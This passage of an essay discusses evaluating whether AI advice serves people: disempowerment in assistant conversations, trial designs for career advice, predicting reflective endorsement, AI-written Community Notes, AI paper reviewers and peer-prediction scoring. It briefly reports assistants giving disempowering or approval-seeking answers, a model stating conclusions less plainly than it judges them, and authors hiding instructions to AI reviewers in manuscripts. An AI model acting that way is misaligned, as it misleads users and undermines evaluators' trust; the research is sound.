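The judges also found a few cases of actual harm, such as users who sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that they regretted it. The true number is surely higher, because someone who regrets taking advice has little reason to tell the assistant. The grades are approximate. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's grade, but on a four-level scale, a judge can be that close and still confuse moderate with severe.

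Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Approval was above average where the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe. It was well below average where the transcript showed that users had acted against their own values, which usually meant that they had expressed regret, but above average where they had adopted a false belief. Asking people whether they regret taking advice therefore identifies only the mistakes they have noticed.

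Training on this kind of approval might make assistants more disempowering. To test this, Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one that a preference model (also called a reward model) scored highest. Disempowering answers would have won more often as the number of answers grew if the preference model favoured them, but their share barely changed. This is more reassuring than the approval ratings, but it also means training with this preference model would do little to reduce the problem.

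### A trial for the career-advice case

The company could find out whether its assistant helps people like the teacher by inviting users who ask about changing careers to join a study. It would randomly assign them to discuss their career with the assistant, to talk with it about hobbies for the same length of time, or to have no conversation. The AI Security Institute's trial had no group like the last one. The company can't stop people from consulting friends or other chatbots, so it should ask whether they did and still count everyone in their assigned group.

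It should also fix the date of the main follow-up in advance. Two years seems about right for the teacher, because it gives her time to stay one more year, as the assistant suggested, and see how her next step turns out. An independent researcher could ask the questions, so participants feel free to criticize.

- **Before the conversation:** What matters most to you in a job? How well does your present job provide it? How likely are you to leave?
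- **Straight afterwards:** How good was the advice?
- **After three weeks:** What have you done about it, and whom else have you asked?
- **After two years:** What work do you do now, and what does it pay? How well does it provide what you said mattered most?
- **After two years, with the transcript to hand:** Given what you knew then, was this good advice? What did it leave out?

The main outcome could be whether people's work now provides what they had ranked first. Recording their priorities beforehand stops the assistant from improving its results by changing what people want. But this measure misses the benefit of helping the teacher realize that she had ranked the wrong thing first, which is one reason to ask her about the transcript as well. Her answer also helps to separate poor advice from bad luck, and a model that could predict it reliably would remove the two-year wait. Someone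 should check the pension figures and other facts separately, because she can't report errors she didn't notice.

If half of the people who have no conversation would answer yes on the main outcome, the company needs about 1,600 people per group at the follow-up for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 percentage points. A company with millions of users could recruit that many, but a small charity probably couldn't.

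Suppose the result is 51% with career advice and 50% with no conversation. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to +4.5 points, so the company can rule out a large average benefit but not a small one. The advice may still have helped some people and harmed others. It may even have been excellent, because people torn between two jobs might do about equally well in either. The benefit would then have to be something else, such as a better understanding of the choice, and the answers about the transcript could provide some evidence of that.

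If the hobbies group did as well as the career-advice group, and both did better than people who had no conversation, then talking to the assistant helped but the career advice added nothing. If people rated the advice highly straight afterwards but did no better two years later, the company should stop treating those ratings as evidence that its advice improves careers.

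## Predicting what people would endorse on reflection

The company could avoid its two-year wait if an AI evaluator could predict what the teacher would think of the advice after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through. Approval given after this kind of reflection is called reflective endorsement. Unlike hindsight simulation, it doesn't depend on knowing how things turned out. Philosophers have long used a similar idea to define what is good for a person, and their disputes reveal choices that a developer would otherwise make without noticing. Models can already predict many of the answers individuals give in surveys. But researchers have mostly tested them on quick answers, and a prediction of someone's reflective view is most useful when that view differs from their quick answer.

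### A better-informed version of you

According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for you is what a better-informed version of you would want for you. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about himself and his surroundings and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie, even if he dislikes the taste.

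The relevant question is what the adviser would want in Lonnie's position, which may differ from what he wants for himself. The pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author illustrate why in the essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, using someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up when it starts, but a version of her who knew everything would not want to.

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a related theory of moral judgments in 1952. In his view, calling an act right is roughly claiming that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and has no personal stake. Such impartiality may suit a judge, but the teacher needs an adviser who shares her preferences, such as her love of long summers and her dread of spreadsheets.

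Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes more generally that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then asks, among other things, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and the company has to answer the same questions. If "we" means the teacher alone, and the ideal conditions are two weeks of thought with help from a pension adviser, researchers could check the prediction by giving her both, but nobody could check it if the conditions included knowing everything.

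### Objections to the ideal adviser

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), concluded that the approach is unworkable. As crazy88 explains the argument, some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may impair your judgment of another. After twenty years as an accountant, the teacher might no longer feel what made a good lesson satisfying. Her adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and then remember them all. Sobel doubts that anyone with all those memories could judge the lives fairly, or even stay sane. An adviser used to so much more might also decide that the teacher, with her limits, would be better off dead. A person's outlook also changes with age, so her adviser at 41 may disagree with her adviser at 60.

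Norlin (1995) reviews two further objections by the philosopher Connie Rosati. The first is that your adviser needs empathy to understand how much blunt remarks hurt your friends, but if you lack empathy yourself, you may see no reason to care what such a different person wants for you. The second is that an adviser able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would have no character of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati hasn't shown that such an adviser is impossible, and points out that both objections apply only to full information. They may not apply to what a person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing.

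That weaker standard seems right for an AI evaluator, partly because real people can come close to meeting it. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument, Gwern reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that Sobel's objections fail if the adviser is allowed to make mistakes.

A modest standard still doesn't solve the problem of order. Railton suggests that we could work out what Lonnie-Plus would want by adding one belief at a time, since we can often predict how a single new fact would change someone's desires. But he admits this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if". Suppose the teacher first spends a day at an accountancy firm and enjoys it, then reads old letters from her pupils, which feel like a pleasant farewell. If she had read the letters first, she might have spent the day at the firm missing her class.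 She would have the same information either way but might reach opposite decisions.

*On the limits of idealized values* argues that no single idealized version of a person has a special claim to be the standard. If that is right, a developer who simulates only one course of reflection has chosen that course arbitrarily.

One response, which crazy88 takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to simulate many versions of the person and let them vote and bargain like a parliament. An AI evaluator could run a cruder version by simulating the teacher's reflection in 20 different orders. If she decides to stay in 19 of them, the order probably matters little, although all 20 simulations share any mistakes the model makes about her. If they split 11 to 9, the evaluator should report that reflection may not settle the question. A commenter on Gwern's summary suggests that in such cases neither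 life is better.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why we should idealize desires at all. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to match. But if the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it isn't obvious why they need correcting. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives the person a more accurate idea of what each option would be like, just as a taster cleans her palate between ice creams to find out which flavour she prefers. The company doesn't have to settle this dispute. As crazy88 points out, a method for finding out what someone values only has to be reasonably accurate, unlike a definition of value, which has to be right in every case.

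### Two proposals for AI

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to humanity as a whole, proposing that a very powerful AI system should be guided by the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they hope to be. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A, though the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this helps Fred by giving him box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that the system would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes would agree, and that developers should attempt this only if they are extremely confident that they can align AI with complicated goals. A comment on crazy88's essay suggests that the system might model how a person decides, separate her values from her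 beliefs, correct the beliefs and run the model again. Separating the two would be difficult because human decisions are messy.

Paul Christiano's proposals rely more on a particular person's judgment. In 2014 he described an AI system that would take whichever action a person would rate most highly after considering it at length. The system would have to predict the rating, but its developers wouldn't need a theory of what is good for the person. Christiano also defined a person's considered judgment as the answer she would reach after a few days' work with an imaginary oracle that could tell her what her considered judgment would be on any other question. Researchers can give people a few days to think, though they can't supply the oracle. But any mistake the person would still make after all that thought becomes part of the target.

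### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors already need predictions like these when a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia. A relative usually acts as the patient's surrogate and tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

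Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed supplementing surrogates with a patient preference predictor, which would use survey data to estimate what similar patients want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and past medical decisions. Doctors or relatives could then ask it which treatment the patient would choose. Surrogates' record is poor enough that such a model might well improve on it, but the 2024 paper argued for the idea without testing it on patients.

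Critics of the original predictor objected that it would decide a patient's treatment from other people's preferences. The personalized version partly addresses this because much of its evidence comes from the patient herself. A harder objection is that autonomy means making a choice, and a correct guess is not a choice she made. Her daughter's guess is not her choice either, but she might prefer to have her daughter decide, even if the daughter is more likely to be wrong. A hospital could ask patients while they are well who they would want to decide. The model may also lack the evidence it needs, because someone who has never thought seriously about life on a ventilator may have left plenty of emails but no considered view.

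### Simulating people from interviews

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to GPT-4o and had it answer questions as that person would. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched about 69% of the participants' answers.

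Two weeks later, the participants themselves matched only about 81% of their original answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided the first figure by the second:

normalized accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

The comparison is sensible because a model shouldn't be penalized for missing an answer that the person doesn't give consistently. But a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that the model was right 85% of the time, and scores can exceed 1. Suppose someone answers "agree" on a random 90% of occasions. She matches her own earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts "agree" is right 90% of the time and scores 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

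Simulations given only demographic details scored about 0.71, so the interviews helped. Still, many survey answers are common enough to guess without knowing much about the individual. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a harder test, with 19 studies and 164 outcomes, using simulations built from extensive earlier survey data on each person. The correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers averaged only about 0.2. Personal data helped the models predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers. Newer models may do better on both tests.

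None of these studies scored predictions against what people thought after careful deliberation. Most of the surrogate studies had the same limitation, since they used patients' answers to hypothetical questions. Asking people again after two weeks measures consistency, but they can make the same mistake both times, as Lonnie probably would have by asking for milk.

### A test with people who change their minds

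Suppose researchers interview 200 people in mid-career, ask each of them, "Would you leave your job for a free year of retraining?" and record their first answers. An AI evaluator uses the interviews, these answers and the briefing material to predict what each person will answer after deliberating. The researchers keep the predictions sealed.

The participants then spend a weekend on the question. They read a briefing that both enthusiasts and sceptics have approved, question people who have changed careers, and talk in small groups. Finally, they answer again in private. Suppose 100 people said yes at first and 100 said no. After the weekend, 40 have moved from no to yes and 10 from yes to no.

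| Method of prediction | Correct among the 150 who kept their answer | Correct among the 50 who changed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first answer | 150 | 0 | 75% |
| Predict "yes" for everyone | 90 | 40 | 65% |
| AI evaluator | 120 | 30 | 75% |

The overall score doesn't distinguish the evaluator from a method that ignores reflection and repeats each person's first answer. Accuracy on the people who changed their minds does, because repeating first answers is always wrong for them. But that accuracy isn't enough on its own, because most of these people switched to "yes", so predicting "yes" for everyone gets 40 of the 50 right.

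To test whether the evaluator can predict which individuals will change their answers, the researchers should compare people who started with the same answer. Suppose that, among the 100 who first said no, it predicted a change for 24 of the 40 who changed (60%) and 12 of the 60 who didn't (20%). The gap is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9. An evaluator that predicted "yes" for everyone would have a gap of zero, because it would predict a change for all 100. A test of this size could detect a large gap but would probably miss one of 10 points.

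Some people would have changed their answers without deliberating, as Park's participants often did. The researchers therefore need a control group that answers twice without attending the weekend. If 30 of 200 controls change their answers, many of the changes in the main group may be ordinary inconsistency. The evaluator should make predictions for the controls too. If it predicts who will change as accurately for the controls as for the main group, it has probably learned who is undecided rather than how reflection affects them.

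The researchers could also test whether order matters by giving a random half of the participants the case for retraining first and the other half the case against it first. If 60 of 100 people in one half end up saying yes and 45 of 100 in the other, the gap is about twice its standard error. That would be some evidence that at least some of these people have no single reflective answer to predict.

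Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, already produces data of roughly this kind. A random sample of the public answers a survey, studies balanced material, discusses it with moderators and experts, and answers the survey again. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters to deliberate on five major issues over a long weekend, while a control group answered the same questions. The participants' policy views changed considerably.

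Old polls would be a cheap first test, but their published results may be in a model's training data. They also don't usually include long interviews, and most concern public policy, so success would be only indirect evidence about career choices. Adding interviews and sealed predictions to new polls would make a better test. Success on either test would not show whether anyone may use such predictions to speak for a whole public.

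### Telling people the prediction

Railton noticed that giving someone the information she needs to discover her informed preferences can alter those preferences. Telling her the predicted preferences may make this problem worse. If the assistant tells the teacher that she would probably decide to stay after careful thought, she may skip the thinking and stay. She might also leave just to prove the prediction wrong. Most people in the British trial said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, so the first reaction seems the bigger worry.

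Researchers could measure the effect by repeating the test with another 200 people and showing a random half of them the predictions about their answers before the weekend. Suppose the final answers match the predictions for 75 of the 100 people who didn't see them and 87 of the 100 who did. The 12-point difference is about twice its standard error and would suggest that seeing the predictions influenced people's answers. A company that showed everyone the predictions would report 87% accuracy and might think its model had improved.

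Hearing a prediction can still help. *Patients want help making effective choices* considers a patient whose doctor tells her what he thinks she would choose after full reflection. She finds this useful as long as she understands where he knows her better than she knows herself, and where he knows her less well. An AI evaluator could help people judge its predictions in a similar way by reporting how often it has been right. In the example above, it predicted that 60 people would change their minds and was right about 30 of them. That record gives a person reason to reconsider their view when the evaluator predicts they will change it, but not to defer to the evaluator.

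The assistant could also mention the consideration behind its prediction without revealing the prediction. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* makes a similar recommendation, that AI raise ethical considerations a person has missed without applying pressure. The assistant might ask the teacher whether she has checked how leaving would affect her pension. The company could keep the prediction sealed until she has decided. If her decision differs from the prediction, she can then look at the prediction and judge whether she overlooked something or the prediction left something out.

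## Evaluating the quality of reasoning and public information

Most residents will learn about the bookkeeping course from a news site, a social media post or a chatbot, and few will read the trial's results. Suppose a local site reports that the course "got 62% of participants into work". The figure is correct, but 54% of the applicants who lost the lottery also found work, so readers will probably think the course helped far more than it did. An AI evaluator could point this out to everyone who opens the page. Such tools are most reliable when they can compare a claim with a source or a later event. Otherwise they mostly measure whether people, or another AI, approve of what they read.

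### What there is to score

"Epistemic quality" means roughly how well a text or a speaker helps people find out what is true. It has several parts, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Quality | A possible check on the news story | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the 62% with the council's records | Whether the story implies that the course caused the jobs |
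| Calibration | Collect the writer's past probabilities and see how often the events happened | Little, but most writers never state a probability |
| Openness about uncertainty | See whether the story gives the number of participants and the margin of error | How much doubt a reader needs to hear about |
| Fair treatment of opposing evidence | See whether the story mentions the comparison group | Which opposing evidence deserves space |
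| Truer beliefs among readers | Quiz people who have read the story and people who haven't | Which questions belong in the quiz |

The last quality is closest to what matters. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests testing chatbots this way, by seeing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after a conversation about related matters. For the news story, researchers could show 500 people the original and 500 a version with a note about the comparison group, then ask them all how many of 100 participants would have found work anyway. They could score the answers against the trial's best estimate, which is 54. Without such an estimate, they could only measure whether readers changed their minds.

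### Five tools and what their scores rest on

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that AI could make practical. One would put context notes beside misleading claims anywhere on the web. An AI system writes each note, and a classifier predicts whether a large consensus of readers would find it helpful. Notes that pass can appear immediately, and readers' actual reactions later show whether the prediction was right, so the score depends on readers' agreement. Forethought roughly estimates that this would cost 1 to 10 cents for a tweet-length text, which is trivial if thousands of people read it.

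A rhetoric highlighter would underline sentences that are persuasive but misleading. It splits a text into explicit and implied claims, retrieves the passages the text cites, looks for faults such as selective quotation or loaded language, and flags the most serious. Readers can check a flagged misquotation against the source, but a flag for loaded language depends on the AI's opinion, and sensible people may disagree about whether "handout" is loaded or merely blunt. Checking an hour's reading could take 3 million tokens (fragments of words) and cost from one dollar to hundreds of dollars, so the tool suits texts with many readers.

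A reliability tracking system would collect a person's public statements, sample some of them, and sort the sample into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person did, then rate the person separately on each type.

The obvious way to game such a rating is to make only easy predictions. Suppose one commentator predicts 50 times that next month's unemployment rate will be within a point of this month's, and is right 49 times. Another makes 50 predictions about whether particular courses will raise employment, and is right 35 times. The first has a much higher share of correct predictions, though anyone could have matched it. It would be fairer to subtract the number that a simple rule would have got right. If always predicting "no change" also gets 49 right and a coin toss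 gets 25, the first commentator scores zero and the second scores ten. Forethought instead proposes separately tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

Vague statements are harder to score. When a councillor says the course "works", the claim is true if "works" means that most participants found jobs, but unproven if it means that the course got them the jobs. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible interpretations. If a true claim scores 1 and an unproven one 0, weighting the two interpretations equally gives the statement 0.5. If 80% of listeners hear the causal claim, and the weights reflect this, the score falls to 0.2. The tracker could survey listeners to find the right weights, but this would hardly be practical for thousands of statements.

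Forethought also proposes tests of epistemic virtue for AI models. In a flip test, a model grades a course twice from the same description, with the course attributed once to the model's developer and once to a competitor. If the grades differ systematically, the model is biased, even if nobody knows the correct grade. The test's weakness is that a model passes if it gives every course the same grade. Other proposed tests would score calibration, or extract every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the model and check each one against sources.

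The most ambitious design is provenance tracing, which would follow a claim back through its citations to the original data and rate each link. Identifying the citations is largely objective, but rating their credibility requires more judgment. Errors also accumulate. If the AI reads each link correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get every link in a ten-link chain right only about 60% of the time.

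### How Community Notes looks for agreement between opponents

X, formerly Twitter, already runs something like the first of these tools. In its Community Notes programme, contributors write notes on posts that may mislead, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide what everyone sees. X instead looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the core of the model:

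r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

In this formula, r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating of note n by rater u, where helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The term μ is the general tendency to approve of notes, and iᵤ is how generous rater u is. fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is large when the two match. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after removing the agreement that shared viewpoint explains. A note qualifies to be shown if iₙ is at least 0.40. A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings, so raters don't have to declare their politics.

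Suppose 100 people rate two notes on a post about the course. Ninety distrust the council (viewpoint +1) and ten support it (viewpoint −1). All are equally generous, so iᵤ is 0, and μ is 0.3.

| Note | Critics who find it helpful | Supporters who find it helpful | All raters | fₙ | iₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "54% of those who lost the lottery also found work" | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
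| "The council is wasting your money again" | 100% | 10% | 91% | 0.45 | 0.25 | No |

The second note gets more votes. But the model fits its ratings as 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1 for critics and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.1 for supporters, so it attributes much of the note's popularity to viewpoint. The example leaves out a penalty that pulls the values toward zero, which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. It also leaves out further filters, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) lists, such as a limit on how one-sided a note's viewpoint can be. Anyone can rerun the real calculation from public code and data, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out.

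Agreement across camps seems to filter out many errors, though it doesn't guarantee truth. In one study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate. But true notes stay hidden when one camp dislikes them. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never won enough agreement to appear. X also represents each viewpoint with a single number. If parents and childless people disagree about a note but are spread evenly across the political camps, the model may treat their disagreement as noise.

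### What the notes do, and what AI writers changed

Community notes reduce sharing, but they usually arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that attaching a note cuts a post's later reposts by 46.1% and its total reposts by 11.6%. Those figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note appeared. Another study estimates an average reduction in spread of 62%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Less sharing is also only indirect evidence about belief, since people may decline to repost something they still think is true. Researchers have found that people trust notes tailored to a post more than generic warnings, but people can also trust a note that is wrong.

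Delay was one reason to let AI write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them, and X allowed the first AI writer in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest AI writer, which their team at SpaceXAI built. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes shown on X. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it proposed its note first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Some AI notes may have replaced human ones, because people have less reason to write a note when a good one already exists.

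Independent evidence suggests that raters like AI notes at least as much as human ones. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The notes' sources may partly explain these scores. The AI cited Reuters about five times as often as people did, while people more often cited posts on X. Raters also called the AI notes unnecessary more often, in many cases because the AI had corrected a joke.

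SpaceXAI's writer is also designed to win raters' approval. Its developers trained one of its two writing models on what raters had found helpful, added a filter that predicts approval, and built a component that can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it seems unlikely to win approval. Miller and colleagues report how many of its notes won approval, but not how many were accurate. This design does little to encourage the true but divisive notes that the rating system already tends to hide.

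### AI as a reviewer of research

AI can also review the research that the news site's story ultimately depends on. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, has compared its experts with several models. In the main test, *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the same instructions as the experts and 45 papers that experts had already rated. The model wrote an assessment of about 1,000 words for each paper, then rated the paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. The table gives rank correlations for five of the criteria, where 1 means two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

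| Criterion | Two experts | GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average | GPT-5 Pro's mean rating minus the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | +9.6 |
| Open science (shared data and code) | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |

The comparison favors the model, because the average of two experts' judgments is less erratic than one expert's and therefore easier to agree with. Correcting for this lowers the overall figure from 0.52 to 0.44, about the same as between two experts. With so few papers, the true figures could be considerably higher or lower.

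Rank correlation also doesn't show the model's main failing, which is pulling very high and very low ratings toward the middle. An ordinary correlation, which is more sensitive to extreme ratings, is 0.57 between experts but only 0.34 between the model and the experts' average. A funder looking for the few outstanding papers should care more about this failing than about the order of the middling ones. Scores also depend on which model is used. On the 33 papers that both models rated, *Appendix A — Results* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 5.1 points above the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.6 points below them, so the same pass mark would be stricter with Claude.

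In The Unjournal's comparison of AI and expert reviews, the written criticisms were more informative than the ratings. *Appendix B — Grant Proposal* describes a paper on forest regrowth that experts placed at the 50th percentile and GPT-5 Pro placed at the 87th, even though an AI judge reported that the model had raised 88% of the experts' concerns. On closer inspection, the model seemed to have missed a very important concern, that the forecasting method had been trained on information from the period it was meant to predict. The judge had counted the model's vaguer remarks about generalizability as a 75% match for this concern. The appendix calls the results preliminary. It puts the cost of a set of expert evaluations at about $1,700, compared with about $1 for a GPT-5 Pro review.

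When experts often disagree, an AI judge can agree with them more than they agree with one another without having better judgment. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that an AI judge comparing pairs of research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. A judge that only predicts majority opinion, including any mistakes the majority makes, could produce nearly the same numbers. If each expert independently picks the more popular report 70% of the time, two experts agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, and a judge that always picks the more popular report agrees with each expert 70% of the time.

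Asking whether each criticism is right is more informative. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The format probably helped the AI reviewers, because each could make at most five criticisms and had to attach evidence, while human reviewers averaged almost nine and wrote as they pleased.

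About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer to a panel. There is less reason to add three, because several models may repeat the same misunderstanding of a specialist field. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans.

Newer models have a different problem. Their answers can be worse than their judgment. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models about 40 research questions that nobody had studied. GPT-6 Astra recognized this 98% of the time when asked for a judgment, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Building the answer from the model's separate judgments raised the 8% to 95%. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim about the course is well established should therefore ask for a verdict first and the discussion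 afterwards.

### The case for building these tools early

Forethought argues for starting now partly because people may more readily support a method for finding the truth before they know that it will contradict them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that AI is taking over more of software development, so anyone with enough computing power may soon be able to build strong tools quickly. Getting people to trust the right tools will be harder, and the first tools will have an advantage.

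Forethought acknowledges that this advantage is also a danger. A mediocre or slanted tool could win people's trust early and keep it by recommending itself over its rivals. Developers can also unintentionally introduce bias through thousands of small design choices. Forethought suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives could publicly test the tools that richer companies build. Flip tests would suit this well because they cost little to run and don't require agreement on the right answers.

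Dependence would be harder to detect, because people who rely on a tool may do well until they lose it. A company could switch off its highlighter for a random tenth of users for a week and check whether those users notice a missing comparison group as often as people who never had the tool.

Writers will also adapt to the evaluation. Klotzbücher and colleagues warn that authors may write for the model instead of for scientific rigour, or hide instructions to it in a manuscript. The local news site could do something milder and add "results may vary" to satisfy a check for uncertainty, without changing its 62% headline. If the AI also scores confident prose higher, the site can write more confidently. Forethought suggests changing the tests from time to time, which makes them harder to game but also makes scores from different years difficult to compare.

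Forethought recommends putting some tools into use before they are very good, partly because some tool will be first anyway. That seems right for source tracing and records of predictions, since users who doubt a result can open the source or look up what happened. The recommendation is much less convincing for a rhetoric highlighter or a single reliability rating, where an early mistake could last for years because nobody can prove it is a mistake.

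## Rewarding truthful judgments when no answer can be checked

We can't use the Brier score to grade a rhetoric highlighter's objection to the word "handout" or a verdict on the teacher's career advice, because no outcome will settle either one. Peer prediction instead compares a judgment with other people's judgments, and gives a judge a high score if her report helps predict what someone else will report. Under some conditions this rewards honesty, but under others it rewards judges for agreeing on something irrelevant, such as the length of an answer.

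### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two judges whenever they agree, but this can reward false reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example. Suppose a product is equally likely to be of high quality, satisfying 85% of its users, or of low quality, satisfying 45%. A dissatisfied user should conclude that the product is probably low quality, but there is still a 54% chance that the next user will be satisfied. If a review site pays her for agreeing with the next user, she does best by claiming that she was satisfied.

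Peer prediction treats her report as evidence about what the next user will say. The site puts the chance that the next user will report being satisfied at 71% if she reports that she was satisfied, and at 54% if she reports that she wasn't. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the next user's report. With a logarithmic rule, the dissatisfied user expects a score of −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. She doesn't have to do the calculation, as long as she trusts the site to do it correctly.

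A common version of the score is

score = log P(other's report | mine) − log P(other's report),

where the logarithms are natural. The first term depends on how probable the other report was given mine, and the second on how probable it was without mine. The score is positive if my report made the other one easier to predict.

Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible if honest reporting is in each participant's interest. Peer prediction usually achieves this only in a limited sense, because it makes honesty a judge's best choice on the assumption that the other judges are honest too. By contrast, when someone can score a forecast against the real outcome, honesty is best whatever anyone else does.

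### Two judges and a stack of transcripts

Suppose the company hires two career counsellors to read transcripts of its assistant's conversations with people like the teacher. Each counsellor is equally likely to form a good or bad impression of the advice, and their impressions match 80% of the time. Each then earns log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 when their reports agree and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 when they disagree. If both report honestly, each earns 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 on average.

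A counsellor who skips the reading and always says "good" matches an honest colleague only half the time, so she averages −0.22 points. If she values the effort of careful reading at £2 and the company pays £10 a point, reading earns her about £4 more than skipping it, which is enough to make up for the effort.

If both counsellors always say "good", each earns zero, because everyone already knows what the other will say and neither report helps to predict it. But this holds only if the company updates its probabilities to match what the counsellors are doing. If it keeps assuming that half of all reports are "bad", each earns 0.47 for agreeing every time, which is more than they would earn by reporting honestly.

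The original method relies on such fixed probabilities. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that raters could collude, and they suggest choosing each rater's partner at random after the reports are in. The raters can also fund one another's rewards, so they can't all gain at once. If the pattern of ratings looks suspicious, the organizer can pay an outside expert to evaluate the product.

### Answers that are surprisingly common

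In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the organizer to know any probabilities in advance. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share).

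Suppose the company asks several hundred former teachers whether they regret leaving. Their average prediction, taken as a geometric mean, is that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. "Yes" then earns log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and "no" earns log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions, which gives respondents a reason to predict carefully.

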